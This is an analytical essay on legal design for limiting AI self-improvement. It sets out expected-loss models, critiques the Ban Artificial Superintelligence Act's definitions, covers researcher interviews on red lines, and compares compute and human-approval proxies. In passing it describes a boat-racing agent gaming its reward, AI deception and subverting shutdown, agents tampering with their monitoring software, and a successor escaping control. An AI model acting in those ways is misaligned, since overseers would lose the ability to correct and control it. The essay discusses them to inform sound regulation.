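Option value can also favour stopping. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, describes a classic problem about developing wilderness. A society that preserves wilderness can still build on it later, but one that builds on it can't restore it, so the chance of learning more is a reason to wait. ICLE and its opponents therefore both want to keep options open, but disagree about whether regulation or the technology is harder to reverse. ICLE has a point if rules create lobbies that defend them for decades, but its argument is much weaker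 if the alternative to regulation is a system that nobody can switch off.

### Comparing the expected losses

Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) restates Kaplow's theory with a simple model. A legislature deciding whether to regulate an action knows only the probability that the action will cause harm. In the simplest case, it compares the one-time cost of writing a rule with the cost of a court case multiplied by the expected number of accidents. If it expects few accidents, it should enact a standard and let courts work out the details when an accident happens.

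Posner's comparison covers the cost of making and enforcing law, but not the cost of getting decisions wrong. Adding those mistakes to his set-up, which is an extension and not something he did himself, allows a comparison of permission, a ban and review of each project. It needs six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that a project is harmful |
| H | The harm if a harmful project goes ahead |
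| B | The benefit of a harmless project |
| m | The share of harmful projects that a reviewer misses |
| f | The share of harmless projects that a reviewer blocks |
| c | The cost of reviewing one project |

If the law permits every project, each one causes harm H with probability p, so the expected loss per project is pH. If the law bans every project and everybody obeys, society loses the benefit B of each harmless project, so the expected loss is (1 − p)B. If the law requires review, reviewers approve a fraction m of the harmful projects and reject a fraction f of the harmless ones, and each review costs c, so the expected loss is pmH + (1 − p)fB + c.

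Setting these losses equal to each other shows where one law becomes better than another. Permission beats review when

H < [(1 − p)fB + c] / [p(1 − m)]

and a ban beats review when

H > [(1 − p)(1 − f)B − c] / (pm).

For an illustration, suppose that 5% of projects are harmful and that a harmless one is worth 1 unit, so that all the other amounts are multiples of its benefit. The reviewer misses 30% of harmful projects, blocks 20% of harmless ones and costs 0.05 per project. These numbers are invented. They give p = 0.05, B = 1, m = 0.3, f = 0.2 and c = 0.05, and the following losses:

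| Harm, H | Permission | Review | Ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.95 | Permission |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.95 | Review |
| 100 | 5.00 | 1.74 | 0.95 | Ban |

Permission is best when H is below about 6.9, review is best between 6.9 and 47, and a ban is best above 47. So a ban can be the right choice even though 95% of the projects it forbids are harmless, if a harmful project does more than 47 times as much damage as a harmless one does good.

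The upper figure depends heavily on how many harmful projects the reviewer misses. If she missed 3% instead of 30%, a ban would be better only when H was above about 473. If she still missed 30% but blocked 2% of harmless projects instead of 20%, the figure would rise only from 47 to 59. The case for review over a ban therefore depends much more on showing that reviewers would catch dangerous projects than on showing that they would be quick and fair to developers.

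Review can also be worthless. It is the best choice for some level of harm only if m + f + c/[(1 − p)B] is less than 1. In the example the total is about 0.55. A reviewer who tossed a coin would miss half the harmful projects and block half the harmless ones, so the total would reach 1 before the cost of review was added. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody can predict what a large successor will be able to do, reviewers of those projects might not do much better than the coin, and the choice would then be between permission and a ban.

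### A stricter reviewer

The example treats the reviewer's error rates as fixed, but she can choose to be stricter. Kaivanto models this choice with signal detection theory. Suppose each project gets a score on a safety test, and harmful projects usually score higher than harmless ones, with some overlap. The reviewer refuses every project above a certain score. If she lowers that cutoff, she catches more harmful projects but also blocks more harmless ones.

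The best cutoff depends on the expected cost of wrongly stopping projects divided by the expected cost of wrongly allowing them, which here is (1 − p)B/(pH). When this ratio is very low, Kaivanto's regulator should stop the activity without waiting for better evidence, and when it is very high she should allow it. In between, she should wait and monitor. In the example, review is best when the ratio is between about 0.4 and 2.8.

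As the harm grows, the regulator should therefore lower her cutoff until she refuses almost everything. If the scores follow the bell curves that Kaivanto assumes, the reviewer in the example could cut her misses from 30% to about 3% by blocking about 70% of harmless projects. With H at 100, the expected loss would be about 0.86, slightly less than the ban's 0.95. A ban would be better only once H reached roughly 230, and only because it would save the cost of review.

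This looks like a serious problem for supporters of a flat ban, since a strict enough reviewer can prevent almost all the harm a ban prevents and still approve the obviously harmless projects. They answer that no real agency would keep refusing 70% of harmless projects while developers complained to Congress. An official who gave in to that pressure would go back to missing 30% of the harmful projects, and at H = 100 her review would lose 1.74, almost twice as much as the ban. So the case for a flat ban depends on officials being unable to stay strict, as well as on the size of the harm. Determining how much real reviewers miss requires evidence rather than algebra.

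### Numbers that nobody agrees on

People who agree about everything except the chance of harm can still want different laws:

| Chance that a project is harmful | Permission is best if H is below | A ban is best if H is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 | 247 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 47 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 9.8 |

If H is 20, someone whose estimate is 1% should permit the projects, someone whose estimate is 5% should review them, and someone whose estimate is 20% should ban them. Better evidence could bring these people closer together, but only if they trust whoever produces it. Kaivanto points out that if the public stops trusting scientists and regulators, each group will act on its own estimate, and the groups will become polarised even if all of them are willing to compromise.

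With AI self-improvement, people may not have the same harm in mind. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there are no clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes. In October 2026, Conitzer, a computer scientist, attended a meeting organised by the safety non-profit FAR.AI. His working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

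Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people imagined different outcomes, assuming the process did not stall. Some expected a much stronger version of today's AI, which would hack systems and prove theorems but mostly stay inside computers. Others expected AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. A third possibility is AI that understands the world so differently that people could not follow its decisions even if it tried to consult them. He compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. He doesn't know how anyone would show which outcome to expect, so he would want that to be clear before anyone goes ahead.

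Posner has a more general objection to models like this one. A legislature could hold hearings to estimate the costs and probabilities, but it would need other estimates to decide whether the hearings were worth their cost. If the hearings were thorough enough to supply every number, the legislature would also know enough to write the ideal rule and wouldn't need a standard. He observes that in practice legislatures mostly copy earlier laws. He still thinks such models can be useful because they draw attention to things lawmakers should consider, even when nobody can measure them precisely. That is a reasonable defence of using the six quantities above, provided the figure of 47 isn't treated as a finding.

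Each side wants the other to supply the missing numbers. Opponents of a ban say that lawmakers shouldn't forbid useful research because of a guessed probability. Supporters reply that allowing the research also relies on a guess, namely that p or H is small. Conitzer is closer to the supporters on this point, since he writes that nobody can claim the process is safe as long as people don't understand the risks.

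Regulators could partly avoid the dispute by limiting H. Many countries have "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test a new product under supervision, on a small scale and usually for about six months. Kaivanto explains that these restrictions limit the harm from a mistake enough to make waiting and monitoring sensible. But he considers sandboxes unsuitable for general-purpose AI models, because the models have so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate how much harm a mistake would do. Sandboxes seem more promising for experiments in which agents improve a small model that never leaves the laboratory.

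### Harms with no upper bound

Some people would reject any finite value for H because they think no multiple of a smaller loss can equal human extinction. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, 2014) reserves precaution for systemic harm that could mean total, irreversible ruin, and in such cases would require whoever proposes the activity to prove it safe. Loss of control over AI would qualify if it could end in extinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which governments may regulate AI's existential risk without conclusive evidence of it. But Sunstein also wants governments to choose the cheapest way of reducing a risk, so the principle supports taking some action but doesn't establish that the action should be a ban.

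The comparison works only if H is finite. If H is infinite, permission has an infinite expected loss however small p is, and so does any review that misses even one harmful project in a billion. A ban avoids this only if no harmful project could go ahead illegally. Otherwise all three laws have an infinite expected loss, and the comparison can't rank them. For reasons like this, Kaivanto insists that the costs stay finite. The method weighs one loss against another, so people who refuse to trade off a value against anything else can't use it.

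The opposite mistake is what philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed stranger gets your wallet by threatening a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. In *Rules for Robots*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Broughel advises AI regulators to avoid this mistake.

When H is large but finite, the best choice depends on how likely projects are to be harmful. Suppose H is a million. If 5% of projects are harmful, review beats a ban only if the reviewer misses fewer than about one harmful project in 70,000, which no agency could promise. If only one project in a million is harmful, the ordinary reviewer who misses 30% is again the best choice, with a loss of about 0.55, compared with 1 for either a ban or permission. People who want a ban therefore have to defend their probability as well as the size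 of the catastrophe. Scher and colleagues do so when they call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Broughel's warning has little force against a probability that high, but it would have some against one in a billion.

### Projects that ignore the ban

If the ban stops every harmful project, it is the best option when the level of harm is above 47. Suppose instead that 20% of harmful projects go ahead illegally, perhaps because developers hide them or move abroad. If the same developers would also avoid review, this threshold rises only to about 59. But review may drive fewer developers into hiding, because they have some hope of approval. If review still let through only 30% of harmful projects in total, including the hidden ones, the ban would be better than review only above 142. If 30% of harmful projects ignored the ban, it would not be better than this review at any level of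 harm.

Rival countries are the hardest case, because one government can't forbid what happens in another. Conitzer analyses this as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each gains 1 from its own recursive self-improvement and nothing from the other's. Each process also does expected damage r to both of them. The right choice depends on r, and on whether a second process adds to the danger:

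| Expected damage, r | Does a second process add to the risk? | What each player should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | Go ahead, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Yes | Go ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did |
| 3/2 | Yes | Refrain whatever the other does |
| 3/2 | No | Copy the other player |

When r is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player would be tempted to break an agreement to stop even if certain the other would keep it, so the agreement would need penalties.

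Conitzer thinks the last row is closer to an argument people actually give for going ahead. Two neighbours share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, either one's candles would burn it down, so if one neighbour lights candles, the other might as well enjoy some too. But neither would light them if they expected the other not to. An agreement here needs inspection more than punishment, because a player that can see the other complying has no reason to cheat.

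If a rival is certain to go ahead, a national ban still prevents some harm in the game where a second process adds risk, but in the game where it adds none, the ban gives up the benefit and prevents nothing. Opponents of a ban can use the flammable house to argue that the United States shouldn't stop alone, and supporters can use it to argue for an agreement, which would be easier to keep than most people assume. Conitzer suspects that the players may go ahead mainly out of habit, because they have always lit small candles without starting a fire, and he thinks they should be able to agree on the safer choice.

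### Safety research that a ban would block

The benefit B is an average, and a few projects may be worth far more than the rest. For example, Anthropic's agents made rapid progress on the safety problem of supervising stronger models, and a ban on AI systems doing AI research would stop that work too. Suppose that one harmless project in ten is safety research worth 20 units, while the others are still worth 1. The average benefit rises to 2.9, and a ban is then best only if the harm exceeds about 144, up from 47. This calculation leaves out that successful safety research would also make later projects less dangerous.

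Supporters of a ban could exempt safety research in advance, but they would have to define it well enough to stop developers from labelling all their other work as safety research. They can also argue that people would continue this research during a ban and have more time before they needed the results.

Conitzer doubts that AI can completely take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He calls fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI system to do all the remaining alignment work, building it is the last alignment work they do themselves, and they have to get it right without its help. He sees nothing wrong with accepting some help from AI, and thinks that if recursive self-improvement is going to start anyway, an automated safety process alongside it is better than nothing. But he has the impression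 that even the people most enthusiastic about automating this research don't feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

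## Whether the forbidden conduct can be defined

Supporters of a ban who wanted to exempt safety research would have to define that research carefully. They would first have to define self-improvement, and the best-known American bill shows how hard that is.

### The precursor clause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act restricts self-improvement indirectly, through its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and Reason reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call reports that others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

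The clause covers systems that a company uses only internally, so a developer could not avoid it by keeping its best model for its own researchers. Because the clause also includes the word "possess", a university that had downloaded a capable open-weight model would break the law by keeping the file. "Capacity" is broad too, since nearly any chatbot can deceive people if asked to bluff in a game.

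Reason argues that the clause would outlaw AI that frontier developers already have, citing the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A model that automates research has the trait regardless of how much time it saves, though people might dispute whether the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

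The sponsors could accept this. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Someone who agrees might want today's strongest models banned as well. Banning them would be consistent with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI, because a model that only reads medical scans probably has none of the traits.

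However, the rest of the bill fits this reading badly. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the new department. If nearly all of those systems already had a forbidden trait, the department would have almost nothing to charter.

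The sponsors could argue instead that "automate" refers to the whole process of AI research, which no model can yet carry out alone. A court might well prefer this interpretation, since judges try not to read one part of a statute in a way that makes another pointless. This reading contradicts the sponsors' press release, but many American judges give little weight to what a bill's supporters say about it. The harder problem is "greatly accelerate", because a model can speed up research a great deal without automating all of it.

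Developers could perhaps keep their models and remove the forbidden capacity, but this may be hard because the ability to do AI research consists largely of ordinary skills. The summary by Sanders and Casar says the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and gives subverting shutdown commands as an example. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger quote a scientist at a frontier company who thinks a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development). A developer could train its model to refuse such work, but the model would still have the capacity the clause forbids.

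The sponsors have shown that they can tighten a definition. Their early summary would have counted a system as superintelligence if it matched people across many tasks. The bill, as Stan describes it, requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. But the change has a limited effect, since the precursor clause could still ban a system that only matches people because of any one of its traits.

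### Five cases and three definitions

Lawmakers could define self-improvement by what an AI system can do, by how far people are involved, or by how much computing a project uses. These three sample laws are short versions of proposals that already exist:

- **Capability:** "No one may use an AI system that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research." This follows the precursor clause.
- **Human involvement:** "No AI system may train or change a model without a person's approval." This is close to the red line that scientists proposed in Beijing.
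- **Compute:** "No one may start a training run of 10^25 or more operations." This uses the number from the Act's pause.

Suppose the purpose of each law is to stop anyone from creating a successor system that people cannot control. Each law can then be tried on five invented cases:

1. An engineer is writing a training script, and an AI tool suggests the next line.
2. A program tries thousands of designs for a small neural network and keeps the best one. (Google researchers did this in 2016.)
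3. A developer has one model write millions of maths problems with solutions, and trains a new model on them.
4. An agent gets a research question in the evening, runs fifty small experiments overnight and delivers a report in the morning.
5. On a Friday, agents choose a training method, write the code and start training their own successor. Nobody looks at it until Monday.

The purpose gives no reason to forbid the first two cases, usually none to forbid the third, and a strong reason to forbid the last. Whether to forbid the overnight experiments depends on what the agent is studying and what else it can reach on the company's computers.

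| Case | Capability | Human involvement | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Over-inclusive if the tool uses a frontier model | Allows it, correctly | Allows it, correctly |
| Architecture search | Over-inclusive if automating part of research counts | Over-inclusive if a person must approve every design | Allows it, usually correctly |
| Model-written data | Over-inclusive if the model that writes the data is a frontier model | Over-inclusive if a person must approve every example | Allows it if the run is small enough |
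| Overnight experiments | Over-inclusive for routine questions | Over-inclusive if a person must approve every experiment | Under-inclusive if the agent finds a much cheaper training method |
| Unattended successor | Forbids it, correctly | Under-inclusive if one approval covers the whole weekend | Under-inclusive below 10^25 operations |

The capability law leads to odd mistakes because it applies to the system regardless of how anyone uses it. The engineer breaks the law by accepting a suggestion from a frontier model, but not by accepting the same suggestion from an older one. It is also unclear whether the law should test a model alone or with software that others build around it. The legal limit on a test might lie between Claude Opus 5's score alone and its higher score with Intology's Locus software. If the higher score counted, the model would be lawful until Intology wrote Locus,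 and Anthropic might not know the software existed.

The human involvement law is much closer to the purpose, but its effect depends almost entirely on what a person has to approve. If she must approve every step, the law forbids a search program that has raised no concerns since 2016. If one approval covers a whole project, a manager can make the unattended run legal by signing a form before it starts.

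As a middle option, lawmakers could forbid only the last of three stages of research automation that Field and colleagues describe from their interviews. AI first speeds up researchers, then handles parts of a project while people keep the overall direction, and finally carries out complete research cycles alone. A professor in the study expects people to become the bottleneck and companies to try to remove them "by all means". If that happens, companies would have a reason to keep a person involved in name only to avoid the ban.

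The compute law is the easiest to apply, but it applies regardless of what AI contributes. It forbids a large run that people designed and supervised without any help from AI, and it can miss the weekend successor. Suppose the agents build their successor by training an existing trillion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10^23 operations, far below the limit of 10^25. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid that run because it sets a separate limit of 10^23 for further training, so careful drafting can close this gap.

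Model-written data raises a similar problem, because lawmakers must decide which operations count. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to write a token, so a model with a trillion parameters uses about 10^25 operations to write 5 trillion tokens. Training a new model with 200 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 6 × 10^24. That is below the limit on its own, but the whole project is well above it. The EU's AI Act counts the computing that a developer uses to generate synthetic data.

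### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers whether lines of this kind could work. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviewers defined a red line to them as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments if someone crossed it, so the question covered more than outright bans.

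Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split over red lines, and even the supporters saw difficulties. Their doubts therefore had little to do with thinking the danger was small.

A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. The term "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger, but nobody knows exactly how to measure it. A score on a particular test is easy to measure, but a harmless model could pass the test and a dangerous one could fail it.

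Another participant doubted that self-improvement has any natural boundary, and gave compiler optimisation as an example. A compiler is a program that translates code into machine instructions, often changing the code so that it runs faster. Programmers have long used compilers to produce faster versions of those same compilers. A literal ban on self-improving software would cover this practice, which has never endangered anyone.

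The participants also worried about timing. One said a red line could hold back beneficial work if governments set it too early, and would be useless if they set it too late. A scientist at a frontier company expected fixed thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might cross them without much happening. Events since then partly support him. If governments had drawn a line where AI writes half of a company's code, Anthropic would have crossed it between early 2025 and May 2026, and no catastrophe followed. Supporters of such a line could point out that AI also began to speed up the company's research during this period.

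A former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Schauer similarly argues that a crude rule can do better than a clever official who makes exceptions.

Almost all the participants favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research, or more information about the models they use internally. Only five clearly said they preferred these measures to rigid thresholds, though they often said so without being asked. Someone can want both transparency and red lines, so the wide support for transparency does not show wide opposition to red lines.

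A duty to report also needs a definition, but mistakes in the definition do less harm. A company that cannot tell whether its architecture search counts as "automated AI research" can report the search in an afternoon. Under a criminal ban, it might have to abandon the project.

These interviews are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many researchers accept them. Most people invited did not take part, and the sample was not random. Ten participants came through personal connections or recommendations. Field and colleagues used Claude to classify people's positions on some questions, and one person did the rest of the coding.

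The forecasting researcher's objection is also stronger against a single number than against a rule with several conditions. A law could forbid a training run only if it used more than 10^23 operations, AI agents had chosen the method and no named employee had checked the plan. This would forbid the weekend successor and allow the other four cases. But the developer could avoid the ban by not meeting any one of the conditions, most easily by having an employee glance at the plan. Each added condition allows more harmless projects but also gives developers another way to avoid the ban.

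### When a proxy stops working

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, calls a broader version of this problem "governance misspecification". It happens when careless drafting or a new technology breaks the connection between a proxy and the danger, making the law useless or even harmful.

The name comes from AI safety, where a misspecified goal is one that differs from what the designers want. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and went round in circles hitting them. It scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

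Schauer describes how rules can cover too much or too little. Limits on AI self-improvement raise a further problem, because a developer can redesign a project to fall outside a definition, whereas teenagers cannot change their age to get around driving laws. Even a proxy that fits well when a law passes may fit badly once companies have had a year to work around it.

Compute is the proxy AI laws use most, for good reasons. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. A company can train a model to do badly on a test, but it cannot reduce the computing a large training run uses without changing the run. More computing has also generally produced more capable models.

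But the connection weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed limit that was right at the start would be 27 times too high after three years.

Self-improvement could speed this up. Suppose AI agents made research on training methods go twice as fast, so that two years of progress took one. The computing needed would then fall ninefold a year, and the limit would be 729 times too high after three years. A system that takes 10^25 operations today would need only about 1.4 × 10^22, which sixteen H100 chips could supply in roughly ten days. The research that led to this could consist entirely of small experiments that never came near the limit. (The calculation is only a rough guide, because some improvements may work only in large training runs.)

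Even without further progress, 10^25 operations is a generous limit. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third as many, so the Act's pause would not stop anyone from training a similar model from scratch.

An agency could keep lowering the limit as methods improve. The limit would then cover many more projects, including models for weather forecasting or medicine that cannot improve AI. To exempt those models, the agency would need to define which models are "general-purpose", so it would again be writing definitions based on capability.

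### Precise limits and how people avoid them

Tax lawyers know this problem because their clients save money by staying just outside a definition. In 2025, a lawyer who wanted a well-drafted ban on artificial general intelligence used tax avoidance to argue for precision. Governments can function despite losing revenue to avoidance, the lawyer argued, but they could not accept a ban on dangerous AI that developers avoided 80% of the time. The lawyer concluded that the law should name concrete precursors that officials can check before any harm occurs, rather than simply forbid AI that might cause extinction.

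Nuclear controls are the model for this argument. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Exporting countries apply their strictest controls to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The lawyer tentatively suggested equivalents for AI, including the ability to copy itself autonomously and to deceive people systematically.

The argument is right that nobody can enforce a ban on "extinction-risk AI" before a disaster, but its examples are less convincing. "Systematic deception" is hardly more precise than the Act's trait of deceiving humans, and nobody has found a measurable threshold for it like the 8 kilograms used for plutonium. Compute does have a numerical threshold, but better software can reduce the operations needed for a dangerous model far more easily than it can reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb.

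Tax avoidance can also support the opposite conclusion. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares, and she would have owed more tax if it had simply handed them to her. In 1928 she set up a new company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it six days later, which gave her the shares at a lower rate of tax. She had followed every step in the statute, but in 1935 the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose and the arrangement was not the kind of reorganisation Congress had meant. Courts and legislatures have since developed the ruling into broad anti-avoidance doctrines, which apply alongside detailed tax rules.

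An AI law could combine a rule with a standard in the same way. If a developer split a run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations between two subsidiaries and merged the results, a court could ignore the split and count the total. But this would not help against a developer who had found a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Using it would not be avoidance, because she would have an honest reason to do so, and lawmakers would still have to lower the limit.

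A precise definition can also be based on the wrong features. The 1994 American assault weapons ban named particular guns and also covered semi-automatic rifles that took detachable magazines and had at least two listed features, such as a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor. Manufacturers removed some of these features and sold rifles that were otherwise much the same. The drafters had described the features exactly, but most of them had little to do with how many people a gun could kill.

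A good precursor is therefore something a developer cannot remove without also removing the danger. Capability meets this test better than computing or human approval. A developer can use less computing by finding a better method, or add a human signature, and still build the same dangerous successor. If it actually removes the system's ability to do AI research, it also removes much of the danger. However, capability is the hardest of the three to check, and a developer may not know whether its system meets the definition until after training.

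### Leaving the definition to a judge

Lawmakers might give up on proxies and write a standard, such as "no one may create a successor system that people cannot reliably control." The standard would apply however the developer trained the system. It would also sensibly distinguish overnight experiments by an agent that cannot leave its test environment from those by an agent with access to the company's monitoring software.

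But someone would still have to decide which successors people can control. Suppose prosecutors charge the company whose agents trained a successor over the weekend, and the successor has so far harmed nobody. The prosecutors would probably stress how much computing the run used, how well the successor does on research tests, and that no employee was watching. The company would describe its monitoring and the tests the successor had passed. These are largely the same proxies that the lawmakers had hoped to avoid, and the judge or jury would have to decide how much each one mattered.

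Under a standard, a judge can disregard a proxy that is no longer informative, which a fixed rule would not let her do. She can also hear evidence about what the finished system does, while the drafters of a rule could only guess. But she has this evidence because she decides after the training run, and a good definition of "control" hardly matters if the successor system has already escaped. An agency that reviewed the project before the run could stop it in time, but it would have no finished system to examine.

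American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". After trying four times to explain those words, the Court concluded that it could not do so reliably. A developer facing prison under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cite that decision against the clause about traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, although the Act's list of six traits would make the clause easier to defend.

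Congress could reduce this risk by reserving prison terms for conduct it can describe exactly, such as hiding a training run above a numerical limit. It could use the broader standard in licensing, where American courts generally tolerate vaguer language because a refusal does not send anyone to prison. The licensing official would then decide, one project at a time, what counts as self-improvement.

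## What each approach costs to apply and enforce

An official who decides on projects one at a time has to study every project, and each developer has to pay lawyers and engineers to prepare its case. A legislature can avoid much of this work by writing a detailed rule, but it then pays for studies and hearings before it knows how many projects there will be. Kaplow based his comparison of rules and standards on this trade-off. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost people more to interpret and courts more to apply.

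### How many acts a rule must cover

Kaplow gives the example of businesses that dispose of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids. There are many of them, most are small, and few could work out how the fluids affect the environment. If lawmakers specify the permitted methods once, nobody has to repeat the research, either before acting or in court. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the same effort would probably be wasted, because most of the situations the rule covered would never arise.

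If a rule costs D more to write than a standard and saves s each time someone does the regulated act, it pays for itself after D/s acts. As an invented example, suppose a detailed rule on training frontier models costs $20 million more to write than a standard and saves $200,000 in advice, studies and hearings on each training run. The rule breaks even after 100 runs, which takes five years if companies start 20 a year.

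Changes in AI methods might well make the rule outdated before then. If it lasted only two years, it would cover 40 runs and save $8 million, so the standard would have been cheaper. Korobkin similarly argues in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) that as a safety device gets cheaper, leaving it out of a product may be reasonable one year and unreasonable the next, whereas a duty to take cost-justified precautions covers both years without an amendment. Kaplow is less worried about outdated rules, because legislatures often revise tax and environmental rules and a rule that will soon change still gives people guidance in the meantime. An amendment can also be much cheaper than the original rule, since lowering a computing threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 operations requires no new definitions.

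The result changes completely if the law regulates each research task that somebody hands to an AI agent. A company with 2,000 researchers who each hand over ten tasks a day would reach 100 tasks within minutes. Nobody would spend $0.2 million on legal advice about an overnight experiment, of course, so the saving per task would be far smaller. But even a saving of $20 would be enough:

| Regulated act | Saving per act | Acts needed | Acts per year | Time to break even |
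|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | $200,000 | 100 | 20 | 5 years |
| Research task given to an agent | $20 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 at one company | 50 working days |

Kaplow's theory favours rules for everyday agent work, such as a rule that no agent may change the software that monitors it. It favours case-by-case decisions for projects in which agents design a large successor, because these are rare and differ from one another. A law that treated "AI self-improvement" as a single activity would have to use the same approach for both.

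Kaplow notes that even under licensing, an agency must choose between stating a rule for a whole class of cases and answering the same question repeatedly. No agency could answer 20,000 questions a day from one company.

Regulators may also choose badly because, according to Kaplow, they may care more about their own expenses than about those of the people they regulate. An agency that required "adequate safeguards" would save the cost of drafting a detailed rule, but every developer would then have to commission its own studies.

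Korobkin points out that some standards are easy to follow. If the law requires only what is normal in an industry, a company can learn what it must do by looking at its competitors. Such a standard would be easy for AI developers to follow but rather dangerous, because if every frontier developer stopped reading the code its agents wrote, not reading it would become lawful.

### Guessing what a standard requires

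A vague law imposes costs beyond legal fees, because it also affects what people do when they cannot tell what it requires. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), by Richard Craswell and John Calfee, analyses two opposite effects of this uncertainty on a company. The company might fall short and escape punishment, so the law deters it less. But each extra precaution also makes punishment less likely, which gives the company a reason to do more than the law requires.

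Suppose that a developer ought to spend $10 million on safeguards for a project, and must pay a fine if a court later decides that it should have spent more than it did. The table shows how much the developer would spend to minimise its total cost, including expected fines, if it considered every figure in the range equally likely.

| What the developer thinks a court will require | Spending if the fine is $15 million | Spending if the fine is $30 million |
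|---|---|---|
| Exactly $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Between $8 million and $12 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Between nothing and $20 million | Nothing | $20 million |

When the range is narrow, the developer spends an extra $2 million to make sure it avoids the fine. When the range is wide, each extra $1 million reduces the chance of a fine by only five percentage points. With a fine of $15 million, that reduction is worth $0.75 million, so the developer saves its money and risks the fine. With a fine of $30 million, the reduction is worth $1.5 million, and the developer spends twice what it should. Real companies would react less abruptly, since they would think some figures more likely than others.

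In Kaplow's summary of this research, uncertainty about negligence law tends to produce too much care, although very great uncertainty can produce too little. Doctors who order unnecessary tests for fear of being sued are a common example of too much care. A duty to keep a successor under "adequate" control is probably closer to the second case, because nobody yet knows which safeguards work. Raising the fine would be risky because it could turn too little care into too much. A regulator could do better by publishing guidance that narrows what "adequate" could mean.

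People also tend to interpret vague laws in their own favour. In experiments that Korobkin describes, volunteers who read the facts of a lawsuit thought they favoured whichever side the volunteer was playing. A developer is likely to judge its own safeguards just as generously, so it may take fewer precautions than the table suggests and be more willing to fight in court. Judges tend to see harm as more predictable after it has happened, so if an agent escaped, they might condemn safeguards that were reasonable when the developer chose them.

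### What companies know about their own costs

Regulators need to know what a safeguard would cost, and the companies that know have a reason to exaggerate. Kaplow's theory assumes that anyone can find out by paying for research. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, examine the case where only the company knows. They write mostly with banks in mind. Fines and lawsuits after the event may be useless against a bank that caused a huge loss, because it could not pay for the damage. An AI company that caused a catastrophe would not be able to pay either.

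In the model, each company either takes a precaution or does not. The precaution is worth more to the public than it costs some companies, but less than it costs others. The regulator wants only the low-cost companies to take it, but has to set one requirement for all companies.

For an AI example, suppose the precaution is to isolate research agents from the software that monitors them. Isolation is worth $10 million to the public at each company, and costs $4 million at some companies and $16 million at others. A regulator that writes a rule must estimate how common each cost is. It should require isolation if it thinks more than half the companies have low costs.

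A regulator that announces only a standard, such as "take due care", can wait and watch what companies do. If most of them isolate their agents, isolation is probably cheap, and the regulator can require it of everyone. Companies that guessed wrongly then have to rebuild their systems, or find that they spent money unnecessarily. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that waiting is often worthwhile when there are many small companies, because no single company's behaviour can influence the regulator's conclusion.

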